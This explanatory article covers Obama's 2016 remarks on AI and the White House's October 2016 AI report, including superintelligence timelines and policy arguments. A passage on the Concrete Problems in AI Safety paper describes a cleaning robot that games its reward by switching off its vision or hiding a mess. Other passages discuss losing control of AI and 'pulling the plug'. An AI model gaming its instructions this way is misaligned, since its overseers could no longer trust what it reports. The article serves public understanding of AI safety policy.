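# Obama's 2016 public statements on artificial intelligence and the White House Frontiers Conference

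## The Frontiers Conference and the events around it

In 2016, the last full year of his presidency, Barack Obama set out his views on artificial intelligence (AI) in an interview with the technology magazine Wired. He recorded it at the White House in August, and Wired published it online on 12 October. On the same day, his administration published its first report on AI, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. On 13 October, Obama hosted the White House Frontiers Conference in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, a one-day meeting on science and technology that covered AI among many other subjects.

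Obama spoke with Joi Ito, who directed the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in an interview moderated by Scott Dadich, Wired's editor-in-chief. According to MIT News, Obama chose Ito himself. Futurism's *Obama* (2016), published on the day of the conference, places the meeting "last August" in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. This is consistent with Wired's announcement on 30 August that Obama would guest-edit its November issue, the first time a sitting president had done so for any magazine. The announcement is in Carnegie Mellon University's file on the conference, which CASE, an association for university communications and fundraising staff, has put online. Wired planned to release the issue on 18 October and have it on newsstands nationwide a week later, but readers got the interview earlier, on the eve of the conference.

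Narrow AI does particular tasks. A search engine, for example, can rank web pages but cannot drive a car. Madanapalle (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships*, also listed self-driving cars, chatbots and digital assistants as examples. Obama called this "specialized AI". General AI would be at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, so the same system could draft a contract, diagnose a rash and learn an unfamiliar card game. Obama called this "generalized AI", though most people now say artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term was loosely defined even then. *The AI Wars* (2015), an account of a symposium of AI researchers, describes AGI as equivalent to human intelligence only "in some sense". It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Superintelligence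 would be far more capable than any human, and people might be unable to understand or control it. An example would be a machine that out-thinks every living scientist and designs its own successors. Neither general AI nor superintelligence existed in 2016.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), directed by John Holdren, was responsible for AI within the White House. *Exit Memo* (Holdren and Smith, 2017) described OSTP's mandate as giving the President and senior staff accurate and timely advice on the science and technology involved in every issue before them. Within OSTP, Megan Smith led the office of the US Chief Technology Officer (the CTO office), whose job was to advise the President on using data, technology and innovation to benefit the public. Obama had created Smith's post to keep a campaign promise.

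One of Smith's deputies, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, started the year's public work on AI. Fortune (2016) reported on 3 May that Felten had announced four workshops, on law, social good, safety and control, and the economy. The first was due in Seattle on 24 May. Spice (2016) reported in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* that OSTP's workshop on safety and control was set for 28 June at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, with 17 technical experts due to attend. Obama came to the same campus three and a half months later. In June OSTP also issued a request for information on AI, which is a formal government call for public comment.

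The October 2016 report came out of that work. Wright, Hager and Mynatt (2016) noted in *Thoughts from White House Frontier’s Conference* that the White House had coordinated the conference with the release of two documents, the report and a strategic plan for federally funded AI research. The plan got less press than the report.

### The programme and the money

The University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon co-hosted the conference with the White House. Cristin Dorgelo, OSTP's chief of staff, called the choice of city "simple" and Pittsburgh a "natural home" for the discussion, the University of Pittsburgh reported that day. Campus Technology's *President Obama Talks AI, Space Exploration and More at Carnegie Mellon U* repeated the White House's figure of more than 700 participants from universities, companies, government and civil society. Anyone else could watch online.

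A White House (2016) release of 7 October divided the day into five "frontiers", each with its own track of talks and panels:

- Personal: health care and precision medicine, which fits treatment to a patient's genes and circumstances.
- Local: data and technology for cities, including transport, policing and schools.
- National: AI, together with data science, machine learning, automation and robotics.
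- Global: clean energy and climate information.
- Interplanetary: space exploration and the journey to Mars.

Wired's August announcement listed AI with space travel among the "final frontiers." By October the White House had moved AI to the domestic subjects. In describing the track, it referred to companies and thinkers "working to responsibly harness the potential" of AI, wording that suits a technology already in use.

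The administration also announced more than $300 million in commitments. GeekWire (2016) and Campus Technology both listed four items: $70 million for research on the human brain, including Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases; $16 million for the Precision Medicine Initiative, Obama's programme to pool the genetic and health data of volunteers; $165 million to help cities use technology and data on problems such as traffic congestion; and $50 million for small satellites. The $165 million for cities combined public and private funds, according to the Benton Institute's *Harnessing the Possibilities of Science, Technology, and Innovation*. The four items total $301 million. None was specifically for AI, though cities may well buy some AI to reduce traffic congestion.

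### The morning track on AI

The national track ran at Carnegie Mellon from 8:30 until noon. Pennsylvania Governor Tom Wolf opened it. According to the University of Pittsburgh's account, he began with the Declaration of Independence, asking what document could have been more innovative in its day.

Short talks under the title "AI for Good" followed. The schedule in the file from CASE lists Tanya Berger-Wolf on wildlife preservation, Stephen Smith of Carnegie Mellon on relieving Pittsburgh's traffic, and Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins on health care. More talks came after the industry panel, and Pittsburgh Magazine's *5 Things I Learned About AI at President Obama’s Frontiers Conference* reports some of what those speakers said. Robin Murphy of Texas A&M called AI "critical for disasters" because it speeds up decisions in relief work. The magazine reported that it had been used in 26 disasters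 since the attacks of September 2001. Stefano Ermon of Stanford explained how a program can learn to pick out roads, bridges and waterways in satellite images and so map where poor people live. Mike Walker of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, talked about software that finds and stops intruders in computer networks. Michael Boninger of the University of Pittsburgh described a robotic arm that a paralysed woman, Jan Scheuerman, moved by thinking. Electrodes picked up activity in the part of her brain that controls the right arm, and a computer turned it into movement.

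All of this was narrow AI, doing one useful job at a time.

Issie Lapowsky, a staff writer at Wired, moderated the industry panel, "Best Practices in AI". The scheduled speakers were Jeannette Wing of Microsoft, Françoise Beaufays of Google, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Guruduth Banavar of IBM and Raffi Krikorian of Uber. Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM were four of the five founding members of the Partnership on AI, an industry body. Wall Street Daily's *White House Prepares for Rise of the Machines* (2016) described the panel as another attempt by the Partnership to calm fears of a robot revolution.

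Wall Street Daily, an investment newsletter with an open dislike of the Obama White House, quoted only a few sentences from nearly an hour of talk. They are still useful because few other reporters seem to have recorded what the companies said about risk. On common sense, LeCun said that machines could not yet learn by observing the world and that nobody knew how to teach them to. LeCun described this as one mountain to climb, and said researchers could not tell how many more stood behind it. Banavar said that people and machines working together need trust, and that "trust building will take time".

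LeCun's remark is about what machines lacked in 2016. It bears on general AI indirectly, since he could not say when general AI would arrive without knowing how many mountains remained. That does not mean its arrival is far off. Banavar's remark is about whether people will accept the technology. Neither remark is about losing control of a powerful system.

A second panel was titled "Challenges of AI". Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU, Pitt To Host Obama, White House Frontiers Conference* (2016) lists Andrew Moore, the dean of its School of Computer Science, among the speakers. Pittsburgh Magazine reported only a joke from Moore, that in 2036 the country would see its last president who was not a computer scientist. It also reported that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford worried that too few Americans were studying computer science.

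### What Obama said in Pittsburgh

Obama spent part of the day among the exhibits, where he docked a simulated space capsule with the International Space Station and saw drones that inspect bridges. He also met Nathan Copeland, who had been paralysed in a car accident in 2004. Implants in Copeland's brain now let him move a robotic arm and feel with its fingers. Obama then gave a speech and joined a panel. The speech must have come first, because he ended it by calling for the panel to start, although the official records list the speech at 3:21 p.m. and the panel at about 2:05 p.m.

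Obama (2016), in *Remarks at the White House Frontiers Conference at Carnegie Mellon University*, used the words "artificial intelligence" twice. He first praised Pittsburgh as the birthplace of some of the most advanced AI and robotics systems in the world. He later praised the audience for harnessing AI "for the good of all of us", in a list that placed it between criminal justice data and clean energy. He also mentioned the self-driving cars being tested in the city and Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, which he credited to public research funding. He did not mention the report his administration had published the day before.

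The rest of the speech was about science in general. Obama attacked politicians who deny climate change and cut research budgets, called for more girls and more children from poor families to go into science, and closed with Copeland's story. Two days later, in *The President's Weekly Address*, Obama (2016) looked back on the conference and again highlighted the capsule and the brain implants.

Obama's panel was on personal frontiers, meaning medicine. Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, moderated. The other guests were the neuroscientist Kafui Dzirasa, the data scientist Riccardo Sabatini and Zoë Keating, a cellist who became a patient advocate after her husband's cancer. Obama never mentions AI by name in the White House (2016) transcript, but Sabatini and Keating each do once. Sabatini said that researchers were using it to work out how a given drug would act on a given body. Keating imagined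 an AI that would go through a patient's records and flag things for the doctor, with a human still involved at the end.

Obama came closest to discussing the risks of AI when he explained why people resist new technology. Any scientific revolution upsets the status quo, he said. Many Americans make their living by driving, "oftentimes a pretty good living", and they will understandably worry if self-driving cars spread. The fights between Uber and the owners of taxi licences were already familiar, but "driverless Uber" would be harder still. He then turned to health insurance, where his own reform had met resistance from people whose incomes it threatened. GeekWire summarised the passage as Obama acknowledging that more sophisticated AI, robotics and automation will pose challenges for the workforce. That is a fair inference, but it makes a main theme of an example that took Obama two or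 three sentences.

Obama discussed one other technological danger, the theft of medical records by hackers, after Gawande raised it. He said the danger was real, but that overstating it could get in the way of a better health system, and that a badly connected system would be at least as easy to break into.

Obama said nothing about general AI or superintelligence in his speech or on the panel. That morning, the University of Pittsburgh had told its readers about his Wired interview on the future of AI and said he would "continue this conversation" in the plenary session, but he did not. His views on machines that match or surpass people come from that interview, held in the Roosevelt Room in August, so the Pittsburgh conference is the wrong source to cite for them.

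Obama used his last answer on the Pittsburgh panel to defend government. Gawande had asked how to keep a scientific spirit alive in public and private institutions. Obama replied that government will never run the way Silicon Valley does, because "democracy is messy" and because part of government's job is to deal with problems that nobody else wants. Chief executives sometimes gave him advice on leadership. He said their suggestions would be terrific if all he did was make a widget or an app and he "didn't have to worry about whether poor people could afford the widget", or about whether the app had "some unintended consequences".

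Obama granted that government had a lot of inefficiency to fix, but he disagreed with people in science and technology who wanted to "blow up the system" or build a parallel one. He said somebody has to look after veterans when they come home, and that duty isn't on any company's balance sheet. His administration was also pushing the Food and Drug Administration to rethink how it regulates genetic medicine, but he did not want to abolish an agency that keeps quack remedies off the market. He asked the audience, who were used to faster progress in their own fields, not to give up on government when it moved slowly.

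Obama did not include AI among his examples, though the argument also applies to it, since a company that sells an AI system may leave the side effects to others. This answer drew more comment afterwards than anything he said about machines. On 17 October the Los Angeles Times ran a column about the President schooling Silicon Valley's chief executives on why government is not like business.

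## What Obama said about general AI and superintelligence

Dadich began the Wired interview's questions about AI by asking Obama when he had known that the age of AI had arrived. Obama did not name a moment. In an answer that Futurism quoted, he said AI had been "seeping into our lives in all sorts of ways" and that people failed to notice partly because popular culture colours how they think about it. Someone who expects AI to look like a film robot will overlook the software that helps to run a hospital or an electricity grid. Obama gave medicine, transport and electricity as examples of where AI was already in use.

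He then distinguished the AI of science fiction from the AI that existed. In science fiction, he said, "what you hear about is generalized AI", in which computers become smarter than people, decide that people are not much use, and either drug them to keep them "fat and happy" or put them in the Matrix, the simulated world of the 1999 film. Specialized AI, he said, was already taking on "increasingly complex tasks". Crosbie's *Obama Reassures USA* gave the example of Google's AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and had played one move so odd that other professionals took it for a glitch.

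The Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence* quoted him as saying "we're still a reasonably long way away from that," a line many reports picked up. Obama called this his "impression" and said it came from talks with his "top science advisers". By "that" he meant the whole film plot, in which machines have surpassed people and turned on them, which goes well beyond general AI that only matches people. He used one term for both human-level AI and superintelligence, so the quote does not show how far away he thought human-level AI was.

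Obama thought the general AI shown in films was worth considering because it "stretches our imaginations" and raises questions about choice and free will that also matter for specialized AI.

### Hostile people before hostile machines

Obama said that his directive to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry instead about hostile people, with or without state backing, who might break into systems. In Futurism's fuller quotation, he added that this was "not conceptually different" from much existing cybersecurity work, but that the government would have to get better at it because the people using AI against it would be better too. Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* (2016) quotes him in the video of the interview as saying that the vulnerability of many systems would be "coming around pretty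 quick". He introduced the directive with "I think", so it sounds more like a summary of what he had been telling people than a written order.

Schneier (2016), in *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More*, quoted Obama on how to defend against such attacks. Obama said that he increasingly thought about security in terms of medicine, rather than the usual armour or walls. He compared a cyberattack, in which a worm rather than a column of tanks gets into vulnerable systems, to an airborne flu crossing a border. Walls will not stop the flu, he said, so governments need public health systems all over the world, triggers that signal emerging threats, and quick ways of making vaccines. He thought the same model might help with "the AI threats".

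In the interview, Obama imagined an algorithm whose only job was to get at the nuclear codes and work out how to launch some missiles. If it was self-teaching and "just a really effective algorithm", he said, "then you've got problems". Wired ran a separate article on this example, and the security site OODA Loop reproduced its opening, which describes an AI "tasked with stealing US nuclear codes". When one reader of Schneier's blog doubted that Obama had said "AI" and suggested "AV", presumably for antivirus, another reader replied with the same example.

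Such an algorithm would be narrow AI, so the danger did not depend on how far off general AI was. Obama worried about a catastrophe caused by the people who gave the algorithm its task, not by aims it had formed itself.

### The argument in three premises

The interview also covered *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people might lose control of machines much smarter than themselves. Obama's answer is quoted at length in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Obama said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk", who were concerned about a superintelligent machine. Dice's *Obama Talks Artificial Intelligence, Jobs* (2016) noted that Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, had recently helped create OpenAI,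 then a nonprofit research company, and described Obama as more upbeat than Musk.

Obama accepted one precaution, saying there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general AI developing. If people could see it coming "over the course of three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", he said, their children or grandchildren would be able to "figure it out". He did not name any benchmarks or say who would watch for them.

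The case is a serious one. A government has limited attention, and in 2016 hackers and job losses already needed it. People who live closer to general AI will also know much more about what it looks like than anyone could have known then, so work done too early may be work on the wrong problem. Obama did not make that last point, but it is the best reason for trusting the grandchildren. The argument rests on three premises:

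1. General AI is far off, probably by decades.
2. People will be able to see it approaching.
3. Those who see it approaching will have time to act.

All three premises are needed to conclude that a government in 2016 could treat general AI as a low priority, provided that somebody watched for milestones.

If general AI is only five years away, the people now in office will have to deal with it, so the advice not to worry "yet" is bad even if the signs are clear. If it is forty years away but arrives without clear signs, the long wait doesn't help, because nobody knows when to start preparing. If it is forty years away and the signs appear five years ahead, but learning to control it takes fifteen years, people who wait for the signs will start ten years too late.

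That last case is easy to miss because Obama's wording doesn't separate how long general AI will take to arrive from how much warning people will have. He spoke of seeing it coming "over the course of" decades, as if the warning would last as long as the wait, but general AI could take decades to arrive and still come with little warning.

"Figure it out" also presupposes that the problem has a solution. The closest Obama came to offering one, according to Splinter's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life*, was to have "somebody close to the power cord". If pulling the plug works, a few minutes' warning is enough, so the premise about time is easy to meet. But it works only if the system runs somewhere with a plug to pull and the person there realises that something is wrong.

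Obama hedged a good deal about general AI. He said it was decades away, "if ever", because there were also arguments that it was "a lot more complicated than people make it out to be". "Whatever the latest estimates are" may be the more important hedge, because it means he was relying on other people's dates and would have to change his argument if they changed. He also added "if we can see that coming", but did not say what should happen if people can't.

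His hedges about timing mostly point towards a later date, though. "If ever" allows for general AI taking more than five decades or never arriving, but nothing in his answer seriously allows for it arriving within ten years. Yet that possibility came up in the same conversation. Madanapalle wrote that Ito believed true general AI might be as little as ten years away, while in Splinter's account Ito said only that "a few people" thought it was close. Splinter's version is safer because it quotes Ito's words and Madanapalle's does not. In both accounts, Obama heard that some people thought general AI might take less than thirty years.

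### Jobs, wages and inequality

Obama said most people were asking, "is my job going to be replaced by a machine?" and were not spending much time worrying about the singularity, the point at which machines rapidly surpass human intelligence.

Obama described himself as "on the optimistic side", since past technologies had created new jobs, people had moved into them, and living standards had generally risen. But he thought this time might be somewhat different, because AI can be applied almost everywhere. ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* reports his reasoning that highly skilled people do very well because machines extend the reach of their talents and their sales. Low-paid people with few skills "become more and more redundant", and even those who keep their jobs may find their wages suppressed. So AI could increase inequality without causing mass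 unemployment.

He also thought AI would weaken the link between "how much you work and how much you make", since computers would do much of the work. His main example was teaching, which he said was underpaid even though it is a hard job and hard for a computer to do well. He said much the same of nurses, caregivers, artists and parents who stay at home, and he wanted a conversation about what society is willing to pay for. He talked of "redesigning the social compact" and, according to Splinter, alluded to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, without endorsing it. Splinter's reporter, Ethan Chiel, wrote that nurses' unions might be surprised to hear that this conversation still had to "begin".

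Obama often spoke about automation that year. In his January 2016 State of the Union address, he said that technology no longer replaced only jobs on the assembly line, "but any job where work can be automated" (govinfo, 2016). The Economic Policy Institute's *An annotated reading of Obama’s flawed framing of wage and income problems* criticized him for presenting stagnant wages as the inevitable result of technological change, arguing that the right policies could raise them. This criticism applies less to the interview, where he treated pay as partly a matter of what people choose to value, though he named no policy there that would raise it.

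Obama's emphasis changed with the occasion in three remarks about technology and jobs, none of which was about general AI. In Pittsburgh he spoke of drivers who would worry about self-driving cars. Two days later, in his weekly address, he said that investing in science and technology "spurs our country towards new jobs and new industries". Both can be true, since the new jobs may go to different people from those who lost the old ones. He was gloomier in his farewell address in January 2017, saying that the next wave of economic dislocation would come from automation and not from overseas, according to WorkingNation's *President Obama*. He called for better education and for workers to be able to unionise for better wages.

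### Whose values, and who builds the machines

Ito's main concern was how to build a society's values into AI. He felt that 2016 was the year AI became more than a computer science problem. He had raised the question of values with Obama at an earlier lunch, using the example of self-driving cars, and Obama retold the example in the interview. A car can swerve to avoid a pedestrian, but it may then hit a wall and kill the person inside. "It's a moral decision, and who's setting up those rules?" Obama asked. According to SiliconANGLE's *Barack Obama on artificial ‘white male’ intelligence and the kinks that make*, Ito then asked whose values they would be.

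Ito said the people building the core of AI were "a predominately male gang of kids, mostly white", who were more comfortable talking to computers than to human beings. He admitted that the remark might upset some of his own students. Boston magazine's *President Obama Sat Down with MIT’s Joi Ito for Wired* also quotes him as saying that many of these young researchers felt that if they could just build general AI, nobody would have to worry about "all the messy stuff like politics and society", because machines would work it all out.

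Here Ito was criticising the use of general AI as an excuse to put off moral questions until a future machine can settle them. Obama's own argument was somewhat similar, since he was content to leave superintelligence to future generations. His grandchildren, unlike a machine, would have a stake in the answer, but the question would still be put off.

The Media Lab preferred the term "extended intelligence", which MIT News explained as the use of machine learning to augment human abilities. The term emphasises people and fits Ito's view that AI was "very much a societal thing". He wanted the lab to connect computer scientists with social scientists, lawyers and philosophers, and to help communities and leaders who hoped to use AI for good.

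Ito said that many of the thinkers at MIT might be on the autism spectrum and that science needs such differences to advance. Obama agreed. "Part of what makes us human are the kinks," he said, meaning the mutations and flaws that lead to art or a new invention. He added that a perfect system would be static. On that view, a machine that removed every human error might also remove something people want to keep.

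### The government's role, early and late

Obama addressed the question of who builds AI partly by talking about government funding. Somebody had reminded him that the space programme once took half a percent of GDP, which he put at $80 billion a year in 2016 dollars. He said the government was "probably" spending less than $1 billion a year on AI. If people wanted the technology to represent the values of a diverse community, he said, "government funding has to be a part of it". Ito said that academics with some help from government would once have done this research, but most of the billion-dollar laboratories now belonged to business. Obama thought society's commitment to basic research had diminished, and that ideology and rhetoric were partly to blame.

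Obama wanted the government to regulate with "a relatively light touch" at first, while investing heavily in research and keeping basic and applied researchers talking to each other. He said that as a technology matures, fitting it into existing rules becomes harder, and the government then needs to be "involved a little bit more". He wanted the rules to reflect a broad set of values, because otherwise the technology might disadvantage certain people or groups. He did not want officials to force every new technology into an old category.

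Obama gave fairness as the reason for the government to step in later, and he did not connect such intervention with superintelligence. Dice took him to mean that more regulation might be needed later to stop software from "somehow running amok", which goes further than what he said. Obama thought people should watch for milestones on the way to general AI, but he did not say what the government should do when it saw one.

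## How the technology office's work shaped the President's view

Obama told Wired that he based his sense of how far off general AI was on talks with his "top science advisers". Much of the White House's public work on AI that year came from the office of the chief technology officer, where Ed Felten ran a series of meetings and consultations that ended in the October 2016 report. Felten said he was "the quarterback for that" in Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017).

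### From the May announcement to the October report

In his announcement of 3 May 2016, which FedScoop quoted, Felten wrote that AI "carries some risk" and raised hard questions about jobs, the economy, safety and regulation. He promised a public report later that year.

The government also set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence that month. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Felten co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser in the CTO office, was its executive secretary. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency, and from seven offices that work directly for the President, including the National Security Council.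 They were to share what they knew, coordinate the government's own use of AI, help set research priorities and watch for milestones.

A session at Stanford's end of a business summit brought Felten's four planned workshops to five:

- 24 May, Seattle: law and governance, with the University of Washington.
- 7 June, Washington, DC: AI for social good, with two associations of computer scientists.
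- 23 June, Palo Alto: emerging topics and benefits to society, with Stanford University.
- 28 June, Pittsburgh: safety and control, with Carnegie Mellon.
- 7 July, New York: social and economic effects, with New York University.

More than 2,000 people attended in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online.

The Pittsburgh workshop came closest to discussing loss of control over machines. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the example of a self-driving car getting through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. The task is harder if the car's software keeps changing as it learns, and harder still if the car meets other systems that are also learning. The organisers wanted AI researchers to work with engineers who specialise in proving that systems are safe.

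Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) shows that Felten and the university's Bill Scherlis opened the public day. Another 17 people spoke after them, including Andy Grotto of the National Security Council and Jason Matheny of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The speakers at the university's smaller technical workshop the day before included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei of Google Brain, first author of the new paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

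The October report quotes that paper at length. Amodei and his colleagues imagined a robot that cleans houses. It might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision or cover the mess up. While trying out new ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. It might carry habits from a factory floor into an office, where they are dangerous. Its owners can't check every decision about what to throw away, so it has to learn from the few they do check.

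Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon argued that people could not yet see into such systems well enough to predict them. He thought the best protection was to list many bad outcomes and build tests for each. The National Science and Technology Council cited a photo-captioning program that labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla", although it had done well in tests on photos as a whole. The council concluded that practitioners should not deploy a system unless they can justify their confidence that it is safe and controllable. Nothing in this rule limits it to narrow AI.

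OSTP published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on 27 June, the day before the public workshop in Pittsburgh. The office asked about the law, the public good, "the safety and control issues for AI", the economy, research gaps and training. People had until 22 July to reply, and OSTP received 161 responses. Felten and Lyons (2016) released them on 6 September, when they also announced that the Frontiers Conference would include an event on AI.

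The subcommittee wrote the report, and the Council's Committee on Technology reviewed it and agreed with it. John Holdren and Megan Smith signed the covering letter, dated 12 October.

### How far off the report put general AI

Holdren and Smith wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. In the main text, the National Science and Technology Council accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". It saw a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. Each use of narrow AI seemed to need its own methods, and decades of attempts to generalize those methods had "made little headway". The Council also warned against reading too much into success at a single task. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within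 ten years, but they took forty years to do so.

Experts disagreed more than the word "consensus" suggests. In a footnote, the Council put the range of expert opinion at anywhere from 2030 to centuries away. It later cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with the covering letter, which called general AI "very unlikely" by 2036. Someone who gave even odds by 2040 could agree with the letter only if they expected nearly all of that chance to fall in the last four years. The Council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain and cited them mainly to show how repeated polling could track expert opinion. Still, its own evidence better supported saying that general AI was more likely than not to take over 20 years than saying it was "very unlikely" to take less.

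In December, Holdren and Smith signed another letter with three economic and domestic policy officials. It repeats the sentence almost word for word but says "unlikely" instead of "very unlikely". They gave no reason for the change.

### The same policies either way

The Council concluded that fears of superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies whether or not those fears are justified.

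If superintelligence could someday threaten people, the government should be learning now how to make AI secure and controllable, and paying for research on what more capable systems might do. Most of that is worth doing even if the threat never comes, because the AI already in use has problems with security, privacy and safety. An official can therefore act without first settling whether the threat is real. For example, a method that stops the cleaning robot from hiding the mess is useful even if robots never get any smarter, and if they do get much smarter, people will need to know how to stop them from gaming their instructions.

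This has a political advantage because people who disagree about superintelligence can support the same budget. MIRI, which exists because of fears about superintelligence, called the report "very promising" and singled out the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

Some policies make sense only if the fears about AI are justified, such as requiring a licence to build the most capable systems, or negotiating a treaty under which countries stop development at a certain point. If the fears are groundless, those policies impose a heavy burden and achieve little, so an official deciding on one has to judge how likely the danger is. That judgment also affects how much to spend on safety research, since a sceptic and a worrier may both want to fund it, but not necessarily with the same sum.

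This weakness mattered less in 2016 than it would later. Nobody had a system close to general AI to license, and nobody knew what a treaty should measure, so there were few policies that only someone worried about general AI would want. The number of such policies grows as general AI gets closer. The argument depends on a forecast, though it appears not to, because it is about the "near-to-medium term", which would include general AI if it were ten years away.

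The argument also assumes that small risks teach people how to handle large ones. The Council had some grounds for this, because it doubted that machines would advance quickly from human level to far beyond it and thought a gradual increase just as plausible. Gradual progress, unlike a sudden jump, would give engineers practice with each new level of ability before the next one came.

### Milestones and rules

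The Council said that "prudence dictates some attention" to harmful superintelligence, and it recommended monitoring as a practical form of that attention. It asked the subcommittee to follow developments in AI and report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones (Recommendation 10). The subcommittee was also to revise its list of milestones as expert opinion changed and consider informing the public. The Council asked the government to follow the same developments in other countries (Recommendation 11), and asked companies to keep the government informed of their progress, including milestones they might reach soon (Recommendation 12).

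The last of these was a request that companies were free to ignore. Most basic research came from academics and from companies that regularly published their results, but the National Science and Technology Council warned that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make monitoring harder. None of the three recommendations covers what the government should do once a milestone is reached, and Obama had not addressed this in his interview either.

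The Council preferred to adapt existing regulations to AI. It said that when a regulated product uses AI, officials should first ask whether those regulations cover the risk. They should count the dangers AI removes as well as those it adds, and look for ways to keep compliance costs down. Most people who answered OSTP's request opposed broad regulation of AI research or practice at that time.

Drones were one of the technology office's main examples. A federal rule that took effect in August 2016 allowed commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds, in daylight, no higher than 400 feet and within the operator's sight. Officials planned to relax the limits as they gathered evidence of safe flying. This approach works well for drones because an aviation agency already exists and crashes are easy to recognize. General AI would be harder to regulate this way, because a system that can do almost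 any mental task falls under no single agency and its worst accident might have no precedent.

### The report beside the interview

Obama's answers in August and the October report line up closely:

| Subject | Obama in the interview | The October 2016 report |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of general AI | Perhaps three to five decades, "if ever" | At least decades; "very unlikely" within 20 years |
| Nearer risks first | Hostile people who break into systems | Present risks to security, privacy and safety |
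| Watching for signs | "Some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks | A subcommittee that tracks milestones and reports on them |
| Regulation | A light touch early, somewhat more later | Adapt existing rules where they fall short |
| Jobs | Optimistic overall, but worried about low pay and inequality | Higher productivity, but a risk of wider wage gaps |
| Federal research money | "Probably" under $1 billion a year | $1.1 billion in 2015, unclassified work only |

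On security, Obama talked about attackers and imagined an algorithm trying to get the nuclear codes. The Council gave more space to defence, and to programs that find and repair weaknesses before attackers discover them.

Obama and the Council also differed on funding. Obama brought up the space programme, and WIRED's *How Big Is AI?* went further, presenting AI as his next Apollo programme. The Council asked for "a steady increase".

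The October report says little about jobs because the Council left the subject to a separate White House group. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) followed on 20 December. It cites estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two, a range too wide to settle much. For comparison, shrinking and closing businesses already eliminated about 6 percent of jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more. The December report recommends investing in AI, training people for new kinds of work, and helping those who lost jobs while strengthening workers' bargaining power over pay. It also raises the possibility that most of the gains would go to a few "superstars", a more extreme version of Obama's point about machines extending the reach of the highly skilled.

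### Did the advisers persuade him?

The best evidence that Obama's advisers shaped his view is the credit he gave them, in words that Inverse also quotes. The phrase "top science advisers" fits Holdren, his Assistant for Science and Technology, and could easily include Smith. Obama named neither of them, and he did not mention Felten.

The timing also fits. The last workshop was on 7 July and the request for information closed on 22 July, so by August Felten's team had heard most of what would go into the report. According to Princeton Info's *Princeton at the White House*, Felten reported to Smith, who reported directly to Obama, and Felten met Obama in person several times. "The team's main job was to advise the President and his senior advisors," Felten said in a talk covered by The Daily Princetonian's *U. prof Felten discusses role as deputy CTO at White House*.

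Felten also said that before a meeting with the team, Obama took home a large stack of briefing papers, read them, and could quote figures from them months later. This is the closest thing to a record of a briefing, but Princeton Info does not say what the papers were about, and Felten's team also handled self-driving cars and cybersecurity. In his Princeton University interview, Felten recalled briefing officials "in the White House and across the government" as part of the AI work, but did not mention the President. No record has come to light of Obama being briefed on general AI, but that is only weak evidence that he wasn't, because Felten can't talk about some of his work.

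Obama's guess at federal spending on AI was lower than his own administration's count for the previous year. This is a small sign that he was not reciting a brief, since someone with his memory for figures would presumably have given the correct total if he had read it. But perhaps nobody had added up the total by August.

Obama also could not have taken his view from the finished report, which came out about two months after he spoke to Wired. He may have seen a draft or heard its argument in conversation. But he could also have influenced the report, since the staff who finished it in September might well have known what he had told Wired. The word "prudence" appears in both the interview and the report. Either could be the source, or the overlap could be chance.

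Obama had also heard from people outside the government. Fortune (2023) quoted Elon Musk as saying that he used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as President to encourage AI regulation, and noted that the two had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015. TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018) reported that Musk called his years of warnings "futile" in an interview. He seems to have been right about regulation, because Obama still wanted a light touch in 2016. But Musk may have had more influence than he thought on Obama's recommendation to watch for benchmarks. Obama mentioned him in the same sentence as that recommendation, and had credited his science advisers only with the view that general AI was far off. Musk also influenced the office itself. Felten told Princeton University that public warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking were one reason the government looked into AI at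 all.

The close match between the interview and the report is weaker evidence of the office's influence than it looks, because so many researchers held the same view. Two professional bodies of AI researchers told OSTP that most of their field doubted talk of superintelligence, as the responses collected by MIRI show. Obama's advisers probably did give him the estimate, since he said so. But he could have heard the same opinion from almost any computer scientist he met, and might have held it even without the workshops.

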